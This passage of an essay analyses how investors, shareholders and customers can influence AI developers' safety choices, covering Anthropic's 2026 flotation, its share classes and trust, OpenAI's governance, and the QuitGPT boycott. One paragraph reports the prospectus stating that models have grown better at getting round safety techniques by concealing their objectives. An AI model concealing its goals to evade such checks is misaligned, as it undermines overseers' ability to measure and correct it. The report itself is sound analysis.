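A boycott is most likely to hurt a company that needs money soon and has few potential investors. Anthropic's finances suggest it isn't in this position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's October filing with the US securities regulator, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in hand. It also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It could have continued operating for some time without new investment.

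Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to Mowshowitz, who expects it to need more. That is about six times its cash and about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. It will therefore need much higher revenue, more money from investors, or both. Investors may have little power over what Anthropic does this year but considerably more over whether it can carry out its plans for the next few years.

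Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Anthropic was considering selling shares to the public to raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. The chipmaker Nvidia was in talks to invest up to $10 billion of this. Nvidia would have an unusual interest in Anthropic's conduct because AI developers are among the main buyers of its chips. A long pause in training could reduce both Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shares in Anthropic.

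If a few investors refuse to buy a developer's shares, it makes little difference when others are waiting to buy them. If investors offered $150 billion for $100 billion of new shares, those offering a third of the money could withdraw on principle and the developer would still sell every share. Their withdrawal might lower the price, but only slightly if the estimates for public companies apply.

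Investors may have more influence over private companies than public ones. Broccardo and colleagues cite a review which found that selling public shares had little or no lasting effect on their prices, but that withdrawing from other kinds of investment could affect valuations and the cost of capital. Few investors can put several billion dollars into a private company, so one who withdraws is harder to replace than someone who sells shares on a stock exchange. This pressure may weaken as developers go public and can raise money from millions of people.

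An investor in a private round can also negotiate terms before paying. For instance, it could provide the money in installments and release each one only after independent evaluators confirm that the developer's internal monitoring works. Such terms matter more for investors without a vote. The holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so a partner that wanted a say over safety would probably need to get it by contract.

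Investors can ask for such terms, or turn down an AI developer over safety, without announcing it, so it is hard to tell how often they do either. In 2023, Thrive Capital reportedly would buy OpenAI employees' shares only if Sam Altman returned. That condition became public, but it did not concern safety.

Anthropic's filing also sets terms for its investors. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its shareholders therefore accept in advance that it may give up some profit for safety, much as Oehmke and Opp's responsible fund does. But they needn't expect it to give up much. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to pay for safety.

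Investors' reaction to September's calls for a slowdown suggests that the stock market can also discourage caution. On the first trading day after Dario Amodei published his essay, AI-related shares fell around the world. Randall reports that investors worried about how an industry-wide slowdown would affect companies across the sector. One analyst, Gil Luria, didn't think investors would necessarily dislike the calls, because the companies weren't saying they would stop buying computing power or training models. On that view, investors could stay calm as long as they didn't expect developers to give up much for a slowdown.

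## Shareholder votes, founder control and stock-market filings

Shareholders can press management for change instead of selling their shares. The case for doing this is weaker when they can't outvote management, as at several AI developers.

### What shareholders can do

A shareholder can write to the directors or question them at the annual meeting, but the directors don't have to act on what they hear. A shareholder can also file a proposal for a shareholder vote. In the United States, most proposals are only advisory, because company law generally leaves the board to run the company. A board can ignore an advisory proposal even if 90% of shareholders support it, though the directors may then lose votes at their next election.

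| Action | Does it bind the company? | What it could do for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the board | No | Get a public answer about a particular risk |
| Advisory proposal | No, even if it passes | Show managers how many owners share a concern |
| Vote on directors | Yes | Replace the people who supervise management |
| Lawsuit over misleading statements | Yes, if the shareholders win | Make false claims about safety expensive |

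Director elections are binding, but directors can be hard to vote out. Under the default rule in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed director needs only one vote unless the company has adopted a stricter rule. Shareholders who want a more safety-minded board may have to find their own candidates and pay for a campaign.

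People who buy shares in a public offering can sue without majority support from shareholders if the prospectus contained an important false statement or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For example, a developer might tell buyers that independent experts had tested its monitoring system when they hadn't. If the share price fell when the truth came out, the buyers could claim their losses. But the damages go to investors, not to anyone the model harmed, and a developer wouldn't be liable under this rule for a dangerous practice it had described honestly.

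### Counting votes where founders are in control

Shareholders have filed proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Many asked only for a report, for instance on misinformation or the sources of training data. Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta through shares that carry extra votes, while Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote, so the voting results aren't directly comparable between companies.

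If founders hold a fraction f of the votes and all of them oppose a proposal, then

support among outside holders = total support / (1 − f)

| Total support | Outside support if founders have no votes | If founders have 50% | If founders have 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 75% |

If founders hold 60% of the votes and oppose a shareholder proposal, it can receive at most 40%. A 20% result would then mean that half of the outside shareholders' votes supported the proposal, even though the total looks like a heavy defeat.

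The formula assumes that everyone votes, so it tends to understate outside support. If the holders of a quarter of the outside shares don't vote, outsiders cast only 30 votes for every 60 the founders cast. A proposal that gets 20% of all votes cast would then have won 60% of the outside votes.

A founder who loses the vote among outside shareholders still keeps control of the company. The vote may be embarrassing, and it shows other investors that many owners are unhappy, but the founder can choose to accept the embarrassment rather than make the change. Low support for a proposal is also hard to interpret, because a shareholder who worries about AI may still think another report would be useless.

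### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is an example of a developer that went public while giving its new shareholders little power. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It now has five classes of shares, only one of which the public can buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

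| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, with a combined maximum of 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
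| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. It currently has four, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive who chairs the trust. According to Stokel-Walker, the trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' votes normally decide the other three seats.

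The founders' 50.1% lets them win an ordinary shareholder vote, but the trust can choose most of the board through its four seats. The trust has no vote on ordinary proposals, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over strategy or day-to-day management. Trustees who dislike a planned release can advise against it or replace directors, but they can't cancel it themselves.

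The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, so Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can control that bloc. Their control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. Issuing more shares to the public wouldn't dilute their control.

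### What an outside majority could force

Anthropic's founders could defeat a shareholder proposal to let independent evaluators delay the company's releases, even if every outside holder of Class A shares supported it. Together, those outside holders have less than 49.9% of the votes, because each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares. If the proposal were advisory, the board could ignore it even if it passed. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

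| What the outside holders want | Could they force it? |
|---|---|
| Pass an advisory proposal | No, if the founders oppose it |
| Replace the four directors the trust chose | No |
| Replace the other three directors | No, if the founders oppose it |
| Delay a release | No |
| Enforce the trust's rules in court | Only if they meet a high ownership threshold |
| Recover losses caused by a misleading prospectus | Yes, if they win in court |

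They would have a chance if the founders couldn't agree. When no majority of the founders supports either side, the founders' 50.1% of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 70% of Class A votes favoured a proposal, it would get 70% of the total and pass. But with seven founders, a deadlock requires at least one to abstain or be absent, and founders who have worked together for years may rarely be so divided.

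Outside holders can go to court to enforce the agreement that governs the trust, but few will qualify. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing, and must keep that stake throughout the case. A tenth of the company was worth about $150 billion at the offer price. The necessary stake would be smaller, because non-voting shares don't count, but it would still be more than almost any group of ordinary investors could afford.

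Delaware law offers another, much cheaper route. Shareholders who own $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares, or about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price, can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public interest. They would probably struggle to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal stake in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A suit would be hard to win against a board that had considered a safety test and decided to shorten it.

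Outside holders may gain some influence when the founders leave. The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. On a seven-member board, each group would have two or three directors, so even someone who won every contested seat would need two annual elections to get a majority. The trust will still choose most of the directors as long as it keeps its share.

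These rules would matter less to an investor who only wanted a good return. Lichtenberg cites data showing that, since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused this, since founders of promising companies can demand better terms, but the results give investors little reason to insist on equal votes.

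Anthropic's own share sale also suggests that votes are worth little when they can't change anything. Alongside the flotation, the company privately sold $26 billion of non-voting shares at $83 each, the same price as the voting shares. The two classes are close substitutes, because non-voting shares generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unconnected buyer. Still, the buyers got no discount for giving up their votes.

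### Whether founder control helps safety

Founder control blocks shareholders who want faster releases as well as those who want more caution. The first group may well be larger, since investors reacted badly to September's calls for a slowdown. The Anthropic founders' 50.1% of the vote protects safety if they are more careful than the company's average shareholder, but outsiders cannot outvote them if they become less careful.

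Much depends on who decides whether to release a model. Sharma reports that under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that its models add little to the danger rivals already create. A board committee also helps oversee safety. Sharma asks what would happen if these people disagreed, and whether a decision to delay would stand if the company missed a revenue target.

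Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic should be able to afford one. It received about $118 billion from the flotation and the private sale, equal to seven quarters of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Its large commitments to buy computing power might make a much longer delay hard to afford, and a customer that switched to a rival during the delay might not return.

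### Who could overrule the trust

The trust is supposed to restrain the company's commercial side, but in the original design a large enough majority of shareholders could restrain the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as a safeguard for shareholders, with the required majority growing as the technology became more powerful. When Anthropic confidentially began the process of going public in June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust.

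That power was hard for outsiders to examine before the flotation. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was then private. Anthropic published the agreement with its October filing.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees can now overrule the company's trust if they vote together. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten mass resignation to bring Sam Altman back. If Anthropic's trustees ever used their directors to remove Dario Amodei, and the other founders and the staff sided with him, they might be able to reverse the decision by voting instead.

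Employees could also protect the trust, since the founders can't overrule it without their support. Employees who thought the trustees were right about a dangerous model could refuse to help remove them. But employees own shares too, and a long delay could cost them a lot of money.

Even if nobody overrules the trust, it might do little for safety. Mowshowitz thinks its members look suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who spoke to Stokel-Walker, said the founders' involvement could preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

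### The campaigns against the flotation

Investors who couldn't expect much influence after the flotation had a reason to act before it. The SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, urged Anthropic to delay the flotation over safety concerns, according to Investing.com's *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. The group also asked Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to postpone the sale. Both banks were underwriters, meaning they organised the sale and found buyers. On 10 November, the group wrote to prospective investors and urged caution.

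These targets were sensible, because a bank can delay a share sale more easily than a small investor can, and a large buyer can ask for better terms while the company still needs its money. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees investments for the city's public pension funds, also asked Anthropic to pause until it resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*.

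The Center for AI Safety organised the MisAnthropic Statement, which appeared on 18 November. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject what it described as a reckless attempt to amass power. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists signatories who disagree about almost everything else in AI, including safety researchers, people who want AI built as fast as possible, the economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.

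The Center for AI Safety's main charges were that Anthropic warned the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage, that in revising its safety framework in February it dropped its promises to pause unilaterally, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the first charge. He describes self-improving AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve it. On the second charge, he reports that Anthropic won't carry out most of its proposals for slowing AI unless the whole industry does. Sharma notes that the company has kept the option to delay or restrict individual models, but this doesn't commit it to doing so.

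When Amodei rang Nasdaq's opening bell the next day, he said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes the speech. Amodei answered the general accusation of recklessness, but he didn't say what evidence would make Anthropic stop or who would judge that evidence.

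The statement is hard for investors to use as a guide. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed it, although the institute's safety index had graded Anthropic above every other company. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic's grade was only a C+. But an investor who rejected Anthropic and invested in a lower-graded rival might be funding a less careful developer. Some signatories, including a co-founder of xAI, also have ties to other AI companies.

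### How demand held up

The campaigns had no visible effect on the sale. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78 (Compton 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and the sale was larger than SpaceX's (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%.

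The banks also used their full option to buy 147 million extra shares, bringing the public offering to $93.5 billion, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). At the first day's closing price, the shares sold in the offering were worth about $16 billion more than their buyers had paid. Anthropic could apparently have lost quite a few buyers and still sold every share at $83.

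This is only a limited test of whether investors listen to warnings about safety. The MisAnthropic Statement appeared on the day Anthropic set its price, when large investors would already have decided how much to order, and SOC's last letter came only eight days earlier. The valuation was below the $2 trillion Anthropic had been considering, but the company's slower third-quarter growth could explain that by itself, and nobody can observe what the price would have been without the campaigns.

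The critics also had different concerns. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted more scrutiny before the risks became "intertwined with the public capital markets", and later mentioned the danger to retirement savings. An investor could respond to that concern by buying fewer shares, without asking Anthropic to make its models safer.

### What a filing must cover

Going public at least forces a company to publish information. The test for what it must include is materiality. Under US law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect on the company would be.

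Harm to the public is material only when it is likely to affect the company. Shareholders would want to know about an accident that could bankrupt a $1.5 trillion developer. But because they can't lose more than they invested, the materiality test gives the developer little reason to disclose whether the accident would do $2 trillion of harm or $100 trillion.

A fake nude picture of a classmate can seriously harm one teenager without affecting the value of a large company. Such pictures become material to investors only if there are enough of them to cause lawsuits, a ban or a loss of customers.

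### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted 69,800 words of its prospectus to risk factors, about 30% of the document. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic discusses catastrophes, job losses and rogue AI agents as risks to itself, and says little about how its products could harm everyone else. The prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of their own skills.

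Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", in which Anthropic would have to say who checks the AI's work at the organisations that use it, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that investors should want this too, because paying for proper checking may wipe out what a customer saves by using the AI.

He supports the case with a register of 103 AI risks that he helped create. Some of his examples are poor evidence of a gap in Anthropic's filing because he does not link them to its products, including a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. His general point is stronger. A public benefit corporation has to consider the people it affects, so it is reasonable to ask it to account for harm to them, and he says Anthropic's existing reports describe effort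 rather than results.

The prospectus is still unusually frank. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic admits people inside the company share the concern about existential risk. Anthropic also says its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. It says its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline" as a result, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

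These admissions also help people other than investors. A job-seeker or hospital manager can read them for free, and Anthropic could face lawsuits if they were false, which isn't true of most statements on a company's website. Anthropic can reasonably argue that a prospectus is meant to inform buyers of shares, and that the company covers dangers to the public in its separate risk reports.

The number of words proves little, however, because warnings make it harder for disappointed investors to sue, which gives companies a reason to list almost everything that could go wrong. The prospectus lists human extinction alongside competition and the chief executive's reputation, so readers can't easily tell how likely Anthropic thinks each risk is. Mowshowitz also complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal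 company.

Investors might learn more from reports of actual incidents than from a longer list of risks, because incident reports are harder to fill with vague language. A company could repeat "Our models may act outside our controls" in every filing for ten years. If it instead reported that a model broke into another company's systems on a particular date, investors could investigate and ask whether the same failure happened again.

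Cybersecurity offers a partial precedent. In 2023, the US securities regulator adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers attacks that compromise a company's own systems or data. It might not cover a serious incident in which an AI developer's model damaged someone else's systems, so a rule for AI would need to include harm to others as well.

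### OpenAI without a flotation

Altman called going public "ill-advised" in September 2026, and OpenAI remains private. Its outside investors therefore can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, and neither they nor the public can read a prospectus like Anthropic's. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard to know how well a company like OpenAI was governed because it had to publish so little.

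OpenAI's outside owners have no more control over the board than Anthropic's do. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director. When the company adopted this structure in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the other 47%. Even if these owners all agreed that OpenAI was being careless, they couldn't replace the board.

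Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation can stop a release. Its safety and security committee has this power under an agreement with California's attorney general, even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair doesn't sit on the commercial company's board, but many of the foundation's directors do. Aprill suspects that these directors will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

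A future stock-market listing could put this arrangement under pressure. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. Investors would then have influenced OpenAI's safety rules before buying any public shares, by offering less for a company whose foundation could stop a profitable release.

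## What customers' choices say about safety

Customers can put pressure on a developer by canceling their chatbot subscriptions, because the developer then loses money no matter who controls its board. But it is hard to tell from a developer's sales how much its customers care about safety. How much they care depends partly on who would suffer if something went wrong.

| Who suffers | Example | What a purchase can reveal |
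|---|---|---|
| The user | A chatbot company leaks a conversation about the user's illness | How much the user cares about the risk, if they know about it |
| A third party | A fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing messages to pensioners | Concern for the pensioners, but only if the buyer is altruistic |
| Society at large | A model helps terrorists start a pandemic | Almost nothing |

Customers have a selfish reason to avoid a chatbot that might leak their secrets, so someone who pays an extra $5 a month for better privacy is probably worried about privacy. Honest customers lose nothing when a fraudster uses the same model, so they will pay for stronger safeguards against fraud only if they care about the victims. Fraudsters are also customers, and they would prefer weaker safeguards.

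A pandemic could kill a chatbot's users along with everyone else, but one customer's choice hardly affects the chance of it. Suppose a careless developer has a billion users, and if they all moved to a more careful rival, the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone would fall by one percentage point. If each user values their life at $10 million, the move would be worth $100,000 to each of them. But a user who switched alone would lower the risk by only 1 in 100 billion, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to them. A selfish user who slightly prefers the careless developer's chatbot will therefore keep using it, even if they fear a catastrophe.

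Altruism could change this, because eight billion other people share the risk. A user who weighted each of those people's interests at a millionth of their own would value switching at about 80 cents. But the user would have to trust a guess about a tiny effect that nobody can observe. Users may keep the careless chatbot even if they are terrified of a catastrophe, or switch just because they like the other one's voice.

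### Why sales don't reveal the weight on safety

A simple model of the choice gives each chatbot a value, U, to a particular buyer:

U = q − p + w·s + ε

The chatbot's quality, q, is its worth to the buyer in dollars a month, and p is its monthly price. The buyer's impression of its safety, s, is a score out of ten, and w is what the buyer would pay each month for one more point. The noise term, ε, covers everything else, such as habit or a friend's recommendation. The buyer picks the chatbot with the highest U. If w is $2 and one chatbot seems three points safer than another, the buyer will pay up to $6 a month more for it, other things being equal.

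*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that researchers who watch people make repeated choices can infer how much those people value each feature. Economists call this approach random utility theory. It works only if the features vary separately. Suppose three chatbots cost the same, and an analyst has worked out from their sales how much more buyers value the better ones.

| Chatbot | Score on capability tests | Perceived safety | Extra value to buyers each month |
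|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 4 | $0 |
| B | 70 | 5 | $8 |
| C | 80 | 6 | $16 |

Buyers might value ten test points at $8 and not care about safety, so that w is zero. They might value ten test points at $4 and a point of safety at $4. Or they might ignore the tests and pay $8 for each point of safety. All three explanations fit the sales perfectly, and more data on these chatbots wouldn't show which is right. The analyst needs a chatbot that is capable but doesn't seem safe, such as one that scores 80 on the tests and 4 on safety. Buyers would value it at $16 more than chatbot A if they cared only about capability, $8 more if they cared about both, and no more if they cared only about safety.

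Real chatbots may well resemble A, B and C, because people who like a product tend to trust the company that makes it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. Among Claude's users, 76% ranked it among the three providers they trusted most, compared with 41% of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it. Zou couldn't tell whether using Claude made people trust it or people who trusted it were more likely to choose it. But much of AI safety is a credence good, so people mostly learn from daily use whether a model is helpful and polite. If they conclude from this that it is also safe, s will rise with q.

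### What people say they would pay

Choice experiments avoid this problem by using made-up products whose features vary independently. Zou asked each respondent six times to choose one of two imaginary subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in price, whether people at the company reviewed conversations, whether the company used conversations to train its models, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

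Zou estimated the dollar value of a feature by dividing its effect on people's choices by the effect of a $1 change in price. An extra dollar a month made people about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan. A promise that no human would review their conversations made them 11.6 points more likely to choose it, so the promise was worth about $11 a month to them.

| Promise | Average value per month | Value for tasks that aren't sensitive | Value for highly sensitive tasks |
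|---|---|---|---|
| No human reviews conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

These amounts are large for products that many people use for free, and they are probably too high because the choices were hypothetical and the calculation left out the answers of people who chose neither plan. More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

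Ignorance may explain part of that gap. About 60% of respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used an average of 0.34 more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, than otherwise similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. People who care about privacy may be more likely to look up the policy, so this doesn't prove that informing everyone would change their behavior.

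All the promises in Zou's experiment protect the user, but one of them could make other people less safe. A user who pays $11 to keep human reviewers away gains privacy, but those reviewers can catch fraudsters whom automatic filters have missed.

Some customers dislike safeguards more directly. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 people, mostly from online technology communities, about seven chatbots. False answers and content filtering were the most common frustrations, and Grok attracted users with its content policy. For users like these, w may be negative for a safeguard that often refuses harmless requests. Awan and colleagues asked about nine reasons for choosing a chatbot, including answer quality, speed and value for money, but not safety, so the survey can't show how safety would have ranked.

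Trust may also affect whether customers pay for AI more than how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which tasks people want AI agents to do, found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for an agent. Among those willing to pay, trust didn't significantly predict how much they would pay. A developer might therefore lose customers if people distrust it, but might gain little from becoming safer once they trust it.

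An experiment could measure customers' concern for other people by offering them a choice between two equally good chatbots and telling them that independent testers had found one much less willing to help fraudsters. The choice would need to involve real money, as in Burbano's experiment on employers, because people can sound generous in a survey without giving anything up.

### Worried people who keep using AI

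In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That same month, OpenAI reported that it had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. These figures describe different populations, but Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports on a March poll, also found that Americans have been using AI more as their opinion of it has worsened.

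Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports on an online survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2026. Among those who used AI every day, 78% supported slowing or pausing its development so that people could evaluate each new model more carefully, compared with 72% of all adults. The sample wasn't random, so the six-point difference may not mean much, but most of the daily users surveyed clearly saw some danger in AI.

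These users can vote for the pause and keep their subscriptions without contradicting themselves. Someone who gives up ChatGPT loses everything it does for them and makes almost no difference to the risk, whereas a pause that covered every developer could make a large difference. Daily users were more likely than other people to say that competition from Chinese models would be a major problem during a pause, which suggests that many of them had thought about what happens when only some developers slow down.

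A developer's sales don't show that customers approve of its safety record, nor do the polls show that customers would leave over safety. People also support a pause for various reasons, not only to prevent catastrophes. When Just Capital asked supporters what they would most want a pause to address, 21% said data privacy and security and 16% said accuracy, both of which mainly affect the user. Another 20% said AI safety, loss of control or harm, and 23% named nothing in particular.

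### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

Many customers left OpenAI in protest early in 2026. The QuitGPT campaign started after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Donald Trump (TechRadar, *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*). The campaign got much more attention on 28 February, when OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused similar terms.

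That day, the number of Americans uninstalling the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, according to data from the analytics company Sensor Tower cited in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026). One-star reviews rose by 775% and new downloads fell by 13%, while downloads of Claude rose by 51%. Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

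Fewer users left ChatGPT than the percentages suggest. If one user in 1,000 normally uninstalls the app on a given day, a 295% rise means that about four in 1,000 did. ChatGPT's daily American app users fell by 13% that Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but were then only 2% below the previous week, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Visits to its American website fell more, by 17% from the previous week.

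The organisers' figures are hard to interpret. On 2 March, Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that they claimed more than 1.5 million people had taken action, and the figure soon passed 2.5 million. According to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, it included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or only shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The loss of revenue could have been proportionally greater, because subscribers are worth more to OpenAI than free users.

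### How long the effect lasted

ChatGPT uninstalls remained high for at least two months. Futurism cites Sensor Tower figures showing that they were up 413% year over year in March and 132% in April. Some of the increase may be due to ChatGPT having more users than in 2025, rather than to the boycott.

Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs, shows that ChatGPT was losing share well before then. The shares below are of daily US users of the seven leading chatbot apps.

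| Month | ChatGPT's share | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 57% | Not given |
| December 2025 | Not given | Under 2% |
| February 2026 | 42% | About 4% |
| March 2026 | 38.7% | 10% |

ChatGPT's share fell by an average of 2.5 points a month between August and February, mostly to Google's Gemini. In March it fell by 3.3 points. If the earlier trend continued in March, the boycott and everything else new that month accounted for less than one point of the drop.

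Claude's gain was much larger and lasted longer. By May, its app had about 12 times as many daily American users as at the start of the year, while ChatGPT had 12% fewer. But Apptopia concluded that Claude wasn't taking ChatGPT's customers. The share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58% in January to 66% in May. That share should have fallen if most of the new users had been boycotting ChatGPT.

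ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days than over the previous 30, according to the July brief of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). In the three other pairings of apps Apptopia examined, people spent more time in their old app after downloading a new one. The drop is a modest loss for OpenAI, and better answers from Claude could have caused it as easily as anger about the Pentagon. In June, ChatGPT's share of users rose for the first time in 11 months.

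Publicity may explain much of Claude's rise. Anthropic's dispute with the government was in the news for days, and people who had never heard of Claude could try it without objecting to anything OpenAI had done. Claude was also rising before the talks with the Pentagon collapsed. Lee's figures imply that it climbed from 124th place in the American App Store in late January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February.

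### Safety, war or politics

The boycotters had several motives. One of QuitGPT's organisers says in *Raving Against the Machine* that Brockman's donation sparked the boycott. After the Pentagon deal, the campaign's website carried the headline "CHATGPT TAKES TRUMP'S KILLER ROBOT DEAL. IT'S TIME TO QUIT", which Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* quotes. The headline combines objections to a military use of AI and to Trump, so someone who left because of it could have had either in mind.

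A customer can also have several reasons for leaving. Attack of the Fanboy describes Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore who was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding and its rambling answers. When he learned of the donation, he called it the last straw. In the terms of the choice model, q had fallen so low that a political objection was enough to make him cancel. When OpenAI asked in its cancellation survey what would have kept him, he replied, "Don't support the fascist regime." OpenAI presumably has many such answers and may know far better than outsiders why people left.

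Opposition to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance is a safety concern in a broad sense, since both could harm people who never use ChatGPT. The boycott is therefore some evidence that a minority of customers will act on behalf of others. It is much weaker evidence that they would leave over careless testing or poor protection against model theft. Those failings involve no donation and no obvious person to blame, and few customers would hear about them.

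Customers can also organise to keep a product they like. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyses posts from Keep4o, a campaign to stop OpenAI withdrawing its GPT-4o model. About 48% of the reasons people gave concerned their relationship with the model, its style, or the personal support it gave them. Another 33% concerned users' rights or the public good. If a developer withdrew a popular model because it was dangerous, it could face a similar campaign, and customer pressure would then work against safety.

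### What business customers can check

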